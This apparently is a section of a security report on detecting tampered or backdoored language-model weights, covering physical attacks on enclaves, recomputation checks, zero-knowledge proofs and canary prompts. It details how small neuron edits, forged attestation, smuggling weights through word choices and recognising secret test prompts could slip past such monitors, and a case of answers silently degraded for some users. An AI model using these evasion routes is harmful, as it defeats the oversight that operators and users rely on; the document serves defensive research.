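Enclaves are designed to withstand someone who controls a server's software, but three attacks published in 2025 showed that they can fail against someone who can open the server. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all required installing a small device on the server's memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with an older type of memory, DDR4. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5, which the latest Intel and AMD enclaves use. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

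The attacks exposed data inside the enclave. TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys from some machines that were fully updated and officially trusted. Someone with such a key can sign a false report about what a machine is running. The researchers used stolen keys to run AI workloads without any protection while still passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's enclave. An insider who did the same could serve edited weights with an apparently valid attestation.

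Intel and AMD published security advisories, but neither plans to fix the problem, according to SC Media. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix would require changing the memory encryption hardware inside the processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* says such attacks can break an enclave's guarantees but require physical possession of the machine and specialized equipment. It adds that AMD has begun to narrow this gap. Because the TEE.fail equipment is cheap, physical access is a more important barrier than the equipment.

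An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors, an older generation, derive their attestation key. A verifier that still accepts reports from these processors could be trusting forged ones.

Physical attacks are a greater concern with insiders because guards and locked doors keep remote attackers away from the hardware but let employees in. *TEE Anchor* observes that well-guarded data centers resist these attacks better, but a technician who replaces memory as part of the job is allowed inside and has a reason to open the machine. A stolen attestation key could also remain useful after the technician removes the device used to steal it, until the manufacturer revokes the key or the company stops accepting reports from that chip.

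Renting servers provides some protection here. Anthropic said in its design that it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security. An Anthropic engineer who can edit weights normally can't enter a provider's data center, and a technician there normally can't edit Anthropic's weights, so the two would probably have to cooperate. A company that runs its own data centers has to create this separation itself. It can also accept reports only from chips it has registered and, as *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends, put servers in enclosures that record when someone opens them.

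## Can a model's answers be checked against a trusted copy?

A company can check its served model without trusting the machines that run it by recomputing some of the model's answers on a separate copy of the reference weights and comparing the results. In published experiments, this form of inference verification reliably detected large changes, such as a conversion to much lower precision. It should also expose a backdoor if the company rechecks an answer that the trigger affected. However, the main experiments did not test an edit of only a few neurons.

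### Rerunning real answers

The procedure has four steps:

1. The serving machines record every request and answer, along with the settings and the random seed.
2. After the answers have gone out, the company picks some of the records at random.
3. A separate machine, loaded with the reference weights, reads each request and answer and works out which token it would have chosen at every point.
4. A program compares those choices with the tokens the user received and raises an alarm if they differ by more than honest runs do.

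The checking machine reads the recorded answer instead of writing its own because one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Reading is also faster, since a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished text all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times. At that rate, rechecking every answer would take roughly a fifth to a third of the computing power used to write them, and rechecking 1% would take about 0.3% at most.

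Because the check uses real traffic, it can cover requests that no tester would think of sending. It depends on an insider who can edit the served weights not also being able to edit the reference copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) recommends a verification server with its own isolated hardware and software. That server can be slow and tightly locked down while the serving machines stay fast.

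The records need the same protection, since someone who controls a serving machine could make it record a harmless answer and send a different one. The company should record the outgoing text using a system that the serving team does not run. *AViD Workshop 2026* had a separate session on secure and complete logging.

### Why honest runs disagree

Honest servers often fail a test that requires their answers to match the trusted copy's exactly, because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

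The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times under this setting and produced 80 different answers. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects rounding. That order depends on the chip, the software and the batch (the group of requests the GPU processes together), which changes from moment to moment with traffic. In a mixture-of-experts model, other people's requests can also affect which experts handle a token.

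Most services also draw tokens at random, which adds far more variation than rounding does.

### A shared seed removes most of the variation

The random numbers in serving software come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the formula can regenerate them. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, uses this to turn a random draw into something a checker can repeat. In the kind of sampling it was built for, the software gives every possible token a score and picks the highest:

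score = logit + temperature × noise

The logit is the model's raw rating of the token, the noise comes from the seed, and the temperature sets how much the noise affects the choice. A checker with the same seed has the same noise, so it can pick a different token only if its logits differ. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and where they don't, there are typically only two or three candidates.

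For each token, the checker computes a margin from its own scores:

margin = score of the token it would choose − score of the token the user received

The margin is zero if the tokens are the same, small if rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and large if the reference model scored another token much higher. A single token is rarely conclusive, so Token-DiFR averages the margins over many tokens.

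Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine setups. Some setups ran the model correctly but used different GPUs or split the model differently. Others had a fault, such as weights converted from 16 bits to 4, a wrong seed, a slightly higher temperature, or an 8-bit cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier in the conversation at lower precision.

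The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. Each figure is the chance that a faulty batch of tokens looks more suspicious than a fault-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| Fault | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 |
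| 8-bit cache | 0.9218 | 1.0000 | 0.9507 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.7688 | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |

Three hundred tokens is a few paragraphs, so a company could detect 4-bit weights from a single long answer. The result for temperature is weak partly because it pools honest runs on different GPUs, which widens the range the checker has to accept. When the checker used the same GPU type and software as the server, it detected even the temperature fault within a few thousand tokens.

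The seed also makes the check harder to evade. A simpler method ignores the seed and measures only how probable the text is under the reference model. When Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider trying to hide its lower precision, this method did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

A mismatch can have causes other than changed weights. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with random sampling turned off. Two seemed to match the advertised model closely, and the other three diverged more. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference.

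### Fingerprints from inside the model

Tokens are a coarse signal, because two slightly different models usually choose the same one. Activation-DiFR compares activations instead, the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to a prediction. There are thousands of them per token, so the server multiplies them by a random matrix to get a short list, typically between 2 and 32 numbers. The checker does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the lists:

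distance = ‖P × server's activations − P × checker's activations‖

Both sides generate the matrix P from a shared seed, but they don't need to share the seed used to choose tokens. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, as the table shows.

An older method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones, so these are the easiest to reproduce. In tests on thousands of answers, TOPLOC caught every swap among four models, every altered system prompt and every change from 32-bit to 16-bit computation, with no false alarms. The margin for detecting 8-bit computation was small, and Ong and colleagues thought reliable detection might require identical hardware. Activation-DiFR achieved the same accuracy with 25–75% less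 data.

Both fingerprints have a serious weakness because they show only that the approved model processed the text, not that it generated it. A server could produce an answer in some other way and then run the approved model over it to get a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, which checks how the server chose each token.

### Checks built for cheats and thieves

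*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to catch providers that secretly save money, for example by serving a smaller model. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model and, with each answer, commits to a record of the model's predictions. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer to send requests, then reveals itself and demands a proof. A CPU enclave reruns the request at 32-bit precision and measures how far the original predictions were from the exact ones.

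Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, but so few requests need one that the provider loses less than 1% of its speed. On a single request, the method detected 8-bit computation between 1.3% and 10.3% of the time, and a smaller model between 42% and 99% of the time. Low rates are enough against a cheat who cheats often. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and each audit of an affected answer has a 1% chance of noticing, about 3,000 audits find it 95% of the time:

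1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.01)^3,000 ≈ 0.95

Guo and colleagues assume that the provider wants to cut costs and misbehaves on at least 10% of requests, but an insider who plants a backdoor might want to affect only one customer. The auditor also checks answers to its own requests, which would almost certainly not contain the backdoor's trigger.

The method of Rinberg and colleagues is closer to what a company would need against its own staff. It uses the same fixed-seed scores as Token-DiFR, but to stop someone from smuggling the weights out by hiding them in the word choices of ordinary answers. The seed leaves few acceptable choices at each point, so there is little room to hide anything. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the information in the answers remained usable for theft. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

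That limit on hidden messages should also constrain a backdoor. Someone can change which of two almost equally likely words the served model picks without being noticed, but they would be noticed if they made it issue a command that the reference weights would almost never produce.

### Has anyone tried this on a few edited neurons?

The experiments on Token-DiFR, Activation-DiFR, TOPLOC and IMMACULATE did not include a small unauthorized change to a model's weights. The faults they tested either change nearly every calculation the model makes, as lower precision does, replace the whole model, or leave the weights alone and alter the prompt or the sampling. Ong and colleagues mention that a provider might retrain a model to make it biased, but their tests used entirely different models. Rinberg and colleagues focus on theft.

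*TensorCommitments* (2026) considers an attacker closer to the insider in this report, someone who can tamper with the weights, activations or prompts. It gives compromised servers and malicious fine-tuning as examples. Fine-tuning usually changes far more weights than Zeng and colleagues changed when they edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B.

Without the trigger, that edit shifted at most about 3% of the probability between possible next tokens on average. The checks described so far have to tolerate differences in up to 2% of tokens even when the weights are unchanged, so they could well miss the edit. A company should not count on noticing it from ordinary answers.

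### What happens when a triggered answer is rechecked

When the trigger affects an answer, the edited model issues a command that the reference weights would give almost no probability for the same request. The margin at that point should be far larger than rounding could explain.

However, the evidence may be only one or two tokens long. The checker gives the reference model the command as the user received it, so once the command has begun, even the reference model may assign high probability to the rest. Averaging over a large batch would hide such a short signal. Karvonen and colleagues note that with batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, Token-DiFR checks the whole batch, not each answer. They detected rare faults better by counting only the most extreme scores. With a bug that disturbed the choice of 1% of tokens, this gave perfect detection at 10,000 tokens, but a batch of that size contains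 about a hundred disturbed tokens, far more than one or two.

The company also can't raise an alarm over every token the checker would have discarded. Serving software discards unlikely tokens before it draws one, and rounding sometimes pushes a token across the cutoff. In the honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the checker would have discarded about one in 2,000 of the tokens the server sent. At that rate, a 500-token answer has about a 22% chance of containing at least one such token. The alarm therefore has to depend on how improbable the token was, since such tokens in honest runs should usually lie close to the cutoff, unlike the start of a planted command.

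If the mismatch is visible, the remaining question is whether the company rechecks the right answer. When it rechecks a random share f of all answers and the backdoor fires n times, the formula for hashing random pieces of a file also gives the chance of rechecking at least one affected answer:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of answers rechecked | 1 triggered answer | 10 triggered answers | 100 triggered answers | 300 triggered answers |
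|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking a random sample of answers works well against a backdoor that fires often, but badly against one meant to be used only once. If 1% of answers are checked, a single use has a 99% chance of going unchecked.

The formula holds only if the company picks each answer independently and every rechecked mismatch triggers the alarm. If only half of the mismatches do, the chance of detection after 100 triggered answers falls from 63% to 39%. Independence fails if the company samples whole customers instead of single answers, because all the triggered answers might belong to one customer. It also fails if the serving machines can predict which answers the company will pick. The company should therefore choose only after it has recorded the answers, using random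 numbers kept off the serving machines.

A company can randomly sample some kinds of output at higher rates than others. Rechecking everything takes perhaps a third of the original computing at most, so the company could recheck every command that agents issue inside its own systems and only 1% of ordinary chat. It would still learn of most bad commands after they had run, unless it made the agents wait for each check. But one confirmed mismatch would justify comparing the served weights with the reference, and that comparison would reveal the whole edit.

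### Exact reproduction would make small edits easier to see

Much of the difficulty comes from having to tolerate differences that arise without tampering, but some of that tolerance may be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that standard serving software gave results identical to the last bit when each run used the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across GPUs. Only the batch size changes while a server is running, so a company would have to record one extra whole number for each step of computation.

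The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, for which one piece of software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU, and confirmed it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. The checker may therefore not need the same type of GPU as the server. Another approach is to use software whose results don't depend on the batch. This reduced speed by about 20% in one earlier implementation, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports much lower overhead for its version.

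Reproducing answers exactly could expose a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. Suppose an edit changes one token in 1,000 in ordinary answers. A check that tolerates differences in 2% of tokens would miss it. If runs of the unedited model never differ, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of revealing the edit, and ten answers of that length have a 99% chance. Recording the exact probabilities as well as the tokens should reveal it sooner, because even a slight shift would show. Cankaya was concerned with rival states checking each other's data centers and did not test this on edited weights.

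### Proofs that don't require the weights

Rerunning an answer to check it requires a copy of the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof that those weights give a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If a backdoored server gave an answer that the committed weights would not give, nobody could produce a valid proof for it.

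The obstacle has been the time and money that proofs require. Early in 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that an existing system would need about 41 days in total for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Proving has since become much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a proof covering 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents.

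Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The time for a single proof comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the Llama model's name. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random selection of a model's parts. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims to prove answers from ordinary serving software without modifying that software.

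| System | Largest model or main test | Time | What to know about the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Covers every token and the random draw, but does not hide the weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Hides the weights, but does not cover the random draw |
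| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | About 13.9 hours per request | Proves 5 of 163 parts |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | Works with normal serving, with full timings only for small models |

The times are not directly comparable because the proofs cover different amounts of work. FlashProve, for example, processes about 111 tokens per second when it handles 24 requests together, and by default each proof confirms only the next token.

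Proving answers still takes far more computing than rerunning them. At Sable's rate, proving 1% of answers would add 41–50% to a company's computing, while rechecking them on a trusted copy would add about 0.3%. Sable is also unsuitable for closed models, because about 20,000 of its proofs would leak the weights. Solberg intends it for open models and for auditors.

Sable and FlashProve also need a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, which makes the result exact. Sable's version and the ordinary 16-bit model agreed on the most likely token 86.3% of the time. In FlashProve's tests, the two versions disagreed on 6.8% and 9.4% of tokens. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to users for the proofs to match its answers exactly. Otherwise, it would have to tolerate differences larger than those rounding causes.

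A company checking its own employees has less need to keep the weights secret from the checker, so rerunning answers on a protected machine is currently the better choice. Proofs are more useful when the people who need convincing cannot have the weights, or when a dishonest executive might also control the checking machine.

### Anthropic's inference verification project

Anthropic is the only company known to have built such a check for its own production systems. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and retired targets, the company planned in February 2026 to choose one to three ambitious security projects. On April 2 it announced two. One was a prototype of "provable inference", due by September 30, which was to sign the model's outputs in a way that tied them to a specific set of weights.

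Anthropic wrote that very sophisticated attackers might one day infiltrate its systems and "modify our models after we've trained them", either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. It believed that systematically verifying which weights had produced an output would significantly reduce this threat. Anthropic was describing people who break in, but the same check would apply to an employee who already had access. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives protection against insiders as a reason for AI developers to want this technology.

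On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", wording that leaves some doubt about how complete the work is. The prototype now tests whether a particular set of weights produced the answers from production systems. During this work, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which had already caught what it called one extremely rare, benign integrity glitch.

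Signing alone would not expose an edit, because a server with edited weights could still sign its answers correctly. Catching the glitch suggests the signing can detect rare faults in traffic, but it is not evidence that the prototype can detect a small weight edit.

Anthropic also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification". It said the old name suggested too narrow an approach, because several methods could achieve its aim of high assurance in the integrity of the token stream. Two weeks later it used the old name again for FlashProve, which relies on mathematical proof. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress". The October update doesn't mention FlashProve or say whether the production prototype uses anything like it.

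Most of what an outsider would need to judge the prototype is missing from the update:

- how it compares outputs with the weights, and what share of traffic it checks
- how often it raises false alarms, and whether anyone tested it on deliberately edited weights
- who controls the reference copy and the signing keys
- what the glitch was
- whether the signing will extend from internal traffic to customers' answers

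Some secrecy is reasonable, since an insider could use a description of the gaps. Publishing a detection rate for small edits would reveal less and would show whether the prototype addresses the threat Anthropic set out to reduce.

### Changes the company makes itself

Inference verification compares the served model with whatever the company has approved, which may differ from what it has told users. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* illustrates this problem with a case from June 2026. The system card for Anthropic's model Claude Fable said that using the model to develop frontier language models broke the terms of service. If a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests, detected such use, Anthropic would silently make Fable's answers worse. The card listed changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations and doing a small amount of fine-tuning as possible methods.

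Forethought argues that this plausibly conflicted with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. Under the Constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed course. Requests that set off the classifier now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user can see when this happens.

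Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card, but Forethought worries more that a company could do the same without telling anyone. It could make a model less honest on one sensitive subject, or biased toward one government, and do so only for a particular political party or person. Such a change would be quick to introduce and withdraw, and much easier to hide than a change in training. Once a company has built the tools to do this, governments could also pressure it to use them.

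Recomputation could detect such a change if the checking machine ran the reference weights without the intervention. But the company decides what the checking machine runs. If it treats the intervention as part of the approved system, the checking machine will apply it too and the answers will match. An insider could use the same mechanism to add a rule for one customer, especially if engineers were used to seeing approved exceptions.

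Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that apply only under certain conditions, and to describe the disclosed ones prominently. It also proposes a "system spec" covering the whole deployed system, not just the behavior trained into the model. Outside verifiers could eventually check the deployed system against this spec instead of the company's private reference.

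Forethought concedes that the pledges would give fairly weak protection until then. They would rely partly on employees reporting violations, and the person who wrote a rule that affects one customer may be the only one who knows about it.

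## Can test prompts reveal a small change?

Test prompts can reveal very small changes in a model's ordinary behavior, sometimes from a single token of output. They are much worse at revealing what a backdoor does, because the prompt must contain the trigger. A company that sends behavioral canaries (test prompts with known expected responses) will usually learn only that something about the served model has changed.

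Rechecking real traffic requires a record of what users asked, but testing with canary prompts does not. Customers and outside auditors can also send canary prompts. The sensitivity of the test depends on what the tester measures. A benchmark score is generally the crudest measure. Text samples and the distribution of one-word answers contain more information, and the probabilities behind each token contain even more. Testers can also increase sensitivity by choosing prompts for which the model's response changes easily.

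### Benchmark scores and the serving faults of 2025

A benchmark reduces hundreds or thousands of answers to one score, so an edit that improves some answers and worsens others may leave the score unchanged. Small losses are also hard to distinguish from chance variation, as with the 27-billion-weight model that Zeng and colleagues backdoored.

Evaluations can also miss faults that users notice. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three serving bugs. The first began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, and Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. The other two began on August 25 and 26 and lasted between one and three weeks. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

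Anthropic said its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations behind those reports. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its production systems.

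The first bug also shows why a company should send canaries to each server directly. When the bug affected only 0.8% of requests, a tester whose prompts were routed like users' requests would have needed about 370 prompts for a 95% chance of reaching a faulty server. At the peak of 16%, 18 prompts would have been enough. A tester would face the same problem if an insider edited the weights on only a few of a company's many servers.

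### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. They asked a reference model and an altered version to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, and collected about ten continuations of each snippet from each model, up to 50 tokens long. For every pair of continuations of the same snippet, they counted the positions where the tokens matched. The test combines these counts into a distance:

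distance = average match within the reference set + average match within the tested set − 2 × average match between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, continuations match about as often between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. The test raises an alarm when the distance is larger than 95% of the distances between sets that both come from the reference model, so about one in 20 tests of an unchanged model gives a false alarm.

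With 250 continuations from each side, the test detected the median distortion 77.4% of the time. The distortions included conversion to lower precision and watermarking, which biases a model's word choices so that its text can be recognized later. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. This worked even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Full fine-tuning on one subject also affects the model's behavior on others, so a canary can reveal a change unrelated to its own subject. An edit to a few neurons may affect other subjects much less.

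Passing the test is weak evidence that a service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one service, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave detectably different answers from the official versions. But the paper warns against treating a pass as certification, because the test covers only the samples collected.

### Tests built to catch swapped models

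Even one-word answers can identify a model. *One Token Is Enough* measured how 165 models responded to ten simple requests, such as naming a random number or color, in four languages. Language models choose "random" numbers very unevenly. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times it was asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47. Collecting all the answers cost about 21 cents per model.

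To check a service, the tester compares its answers with those of a trusted copy. With all 40 combinations of request and language, the tester could choose a threshold that rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With only eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both rates rose to 10.6%.

This would catch a careless swap, but the impostors were entirely different models. Answers from the same model also varied between hosting companies. The median distance between two hosts was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. A small edit would probably be indistinguishable from this variation. Daily testing would also produce about 27 false alarms a year for a single genuine model.

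Reasoning summaries offer another way to check identity. These are the short explanations that some services show in place of a model's full reasoning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, have an auditor assign each approved model a secret set of words. The auditor trains a small adapter that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries, and later counts them:

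score = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation

A low score suggests that another model wrote the summary. The test works only if the provider runs the adapter, and it covers only the summary, which a separate system may have written. Zhang and colleagues report that the test reliably detects swaps between model families and sizes. They did not design it to find edits within one model, and a model with seven altered neurons and the same adapter would probably use the secret words as often as before.

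### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to build a very cheap canary. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they request one token in reply. After repeating the request, they average each listed token's log probability and compare the averages with earlier ones:

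S = average over tokens of |earlier mean log probability − later mean log probability|

To decide whether S is too large, they shuffle the earlier and later replies together many times and calculate how often a random split gives an S at least as large.

They compared this method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small models. The detection scores in the table run from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1.

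| What the tester compares | Detection score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Sampled text, using model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The main advantage of log probabilities here is their lower cost. The uncertainty ranges for the first and third methods overlap, so the experiment doesn't clearly show which detects more. The algebra questions did well partly because the tester compared accuracy on each question separately, which reveals changes that a total score would hide.

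Chauvin and colleagues say that their method detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. This is true of full fine-tuning, in which even one training example slightly shifts almost every weight, but not of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA's effects. In a model with half a billion weights, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights about as far as 256 steps of LoRA.

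Neither result is much evidence about an edit to a few neurons, which changes a small number of weights by a lot. In the closest experiment, which removed weights from the models, log probabilities still revealed the change reliably when about one weight in 1,000 was missing, the smallest share tested. Zeng and colleagues' seven-neuron edit changed about one weight in 100,000.

Monitoring of real services was also far less sensitive than the laboratory test. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 model services every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0. An S of 1.0 means a typical listed token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. They found 37 suspected changes, but none of the providers they contacted confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share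 details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

A company monitoring its own servers could lower this threshold because it can see all the probabilities and knows when it installed an update. It would still need a very low false alarm rate, because hourly testing means 8,760 tests a year, and a rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms per server each year. Repeating a suspicious test would rule out many of them, since an edit that stays in place keeps affecting the results.

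### How much text would an ideal test need?

KL divergence measures how much evidence each token provides on average. Suppose a tester knows every token's probability under both the reference weights and the edited weights. For each token the server returns, the tester divides its probability under the edited weights by its probability under the reference weights, then multiplies all the ratios together. If the server is running the edited weights, the logarithm of this product grows on average by the KL divergence with each token. No other test of the same tokens catches more edits at the same false-alarm rate than one based on this product.

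The seven-neuron edit had a KL divergence of 0.0022 per token. The tokens needed for evidence of 1,000 to 1 are therefore

ln(1,000) ÷ 0.0022 ≈ 3,100

That is a few pages of text, and it would cost less than 4 cents at the $12 per million tokens that Chauvin and colleagues assume. This length is an average, so about half of all tests that long would fall short of 1,000 to 1. If the evidence is spread evenly over the text, a test needs about 7,400 tokens to have a 95% chance of reaching 1,000 to 1.

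A real tester needs more tokens because, without knowing the edited model's probabilities, they can't calculate the ratios and have to look for any difference across a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more. Gao and colleagues' test used up to 12,500 tokens from each side and still missed the median distortion 23% of the time, even though converting a model to 4-bit weights probably changes it more than editing seven neurons does.

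Rounding further increases the amount of text needed to detect an edit. Servers running the original weights also depart slightly from the reference because of rounding, so a small departure alone doesn't show that someone changed the weights. Collecting more text helps if these errors average out, but a different type of chip may shift the probabilities in the same direction every time.

Testers can need far fewer tokens if they read the probabilities directly. Suppose an edit raises one token's probability from 50% to 51%. A tester who sees only the token the server picks needs about 34,500 replies for evidence of 1,000 to 1, but one who can read the probability needs only one reply, as long as rounding changes the probability by much less than a percentage point. If the company can also reproduce its calculations exactly, as Cankaya did with some standard serving software, any difference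 in the probabilities shows that something has changed.

### Prompts chosen to react strongly

Most prompts are inefficient canaries because a small change in the weights hardly affects the answer. In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed searching for better ones. They worked with image classifiers and adjusted ordinary images slightly to maximize

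sensitivity = sum of (change in each output ÷ small change in each weight)²

Fewer than ten such images detected over 99.95% of the tampering they tried, even when the tester saw only the classifier's top label.

He and colleagues also found that if an image leaves a neuron inactive, small changes to the weights connected to that neuron don't affect the output. They therefore chose sets of images that together activated as many neurons as possible. The blind spot could matter a great deal for language models, because the neurons in Zeng and colleagues' edits stay largely inactive until the trigger appears.

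Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, adapted the idea to language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next. For each sensitive prompt, they recorded the 50 tokens most likely to come first in the answer and treated any other first token as a sign of tampering. One prompt detected between 43% and 100% of the altered models, depending on the model and the type of change. Five prompts together detected at least 99.2%.

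Some of the altered models had backdoors, and the prompts detected these models without containing the trigger. This worked because the attacker in these tests had planted each backdoor by fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, which also changed the model's other behavior. Bai and colleagues did not test direct edits to a few neurons.

*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a related study by an overlapping team, measured how much the choice of prompt affects detection. One optimized prompt detected 42–89% of backdoored versions of a small Qwen model, while one ordinary prompt detected 14–24%. False alarms occurred in at most 1.5% of single-prompt tests at the default settings, and in up to 2.1% when the unaltered model ran at a higher temperature. Preparing 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two GPUs.

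Optimized prompts tend to look like gibberish, so someone who controls the server could recognize them. Bai and colleagues constrained theirs to resemble normal text, and the detection rate with five prompts fell to 93.4%. Prompts also have to stay secret. When the simulated attacker knew half of them, the detection rate for single known prompts fell to zero, while the unknown half worked almost as well as before. A company should therefore replace its test prompts regularly and keep them secret from the people who run the servers.

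Testers can also find sensitive prompts without seeing the weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which the two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. They set the temperature as low as possible. The odds between two tokens are

odds = e^(logit difference ÷ temperature)

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an edit raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities change from 50–50 to 50.25–49.75, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now nearly always produces the same one.

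Such ties are fairly common, partly because computers round the logits. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 short prompts on each of nine small models and found between 105 and 1,182 per model that worked. Using text alone, with five prompts and three answers to each, they got a detection score of 0.90 across all changes and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly testing would cost $2.20 a year. A version of model equality testing adapted to low temperatures scored only 0.61 at the same cost.

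They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. This is better confirmation than log-probability tracking has had, but the confirmed change was a complete model swap, not a small edit.

### Sentinel tokens hidden in ordinary prompts

A server can't treat a canary differently if it can't tell which part of a request is the test. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, hide a few test tokens, called sentinels, inside ordinary prompts:

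1. A trusted party runs the approved model on many short token sequences and stores the resulting logits.
2. The user picks one sequence at random, typically three tokens long, and scatters its tokens through a real prompt.
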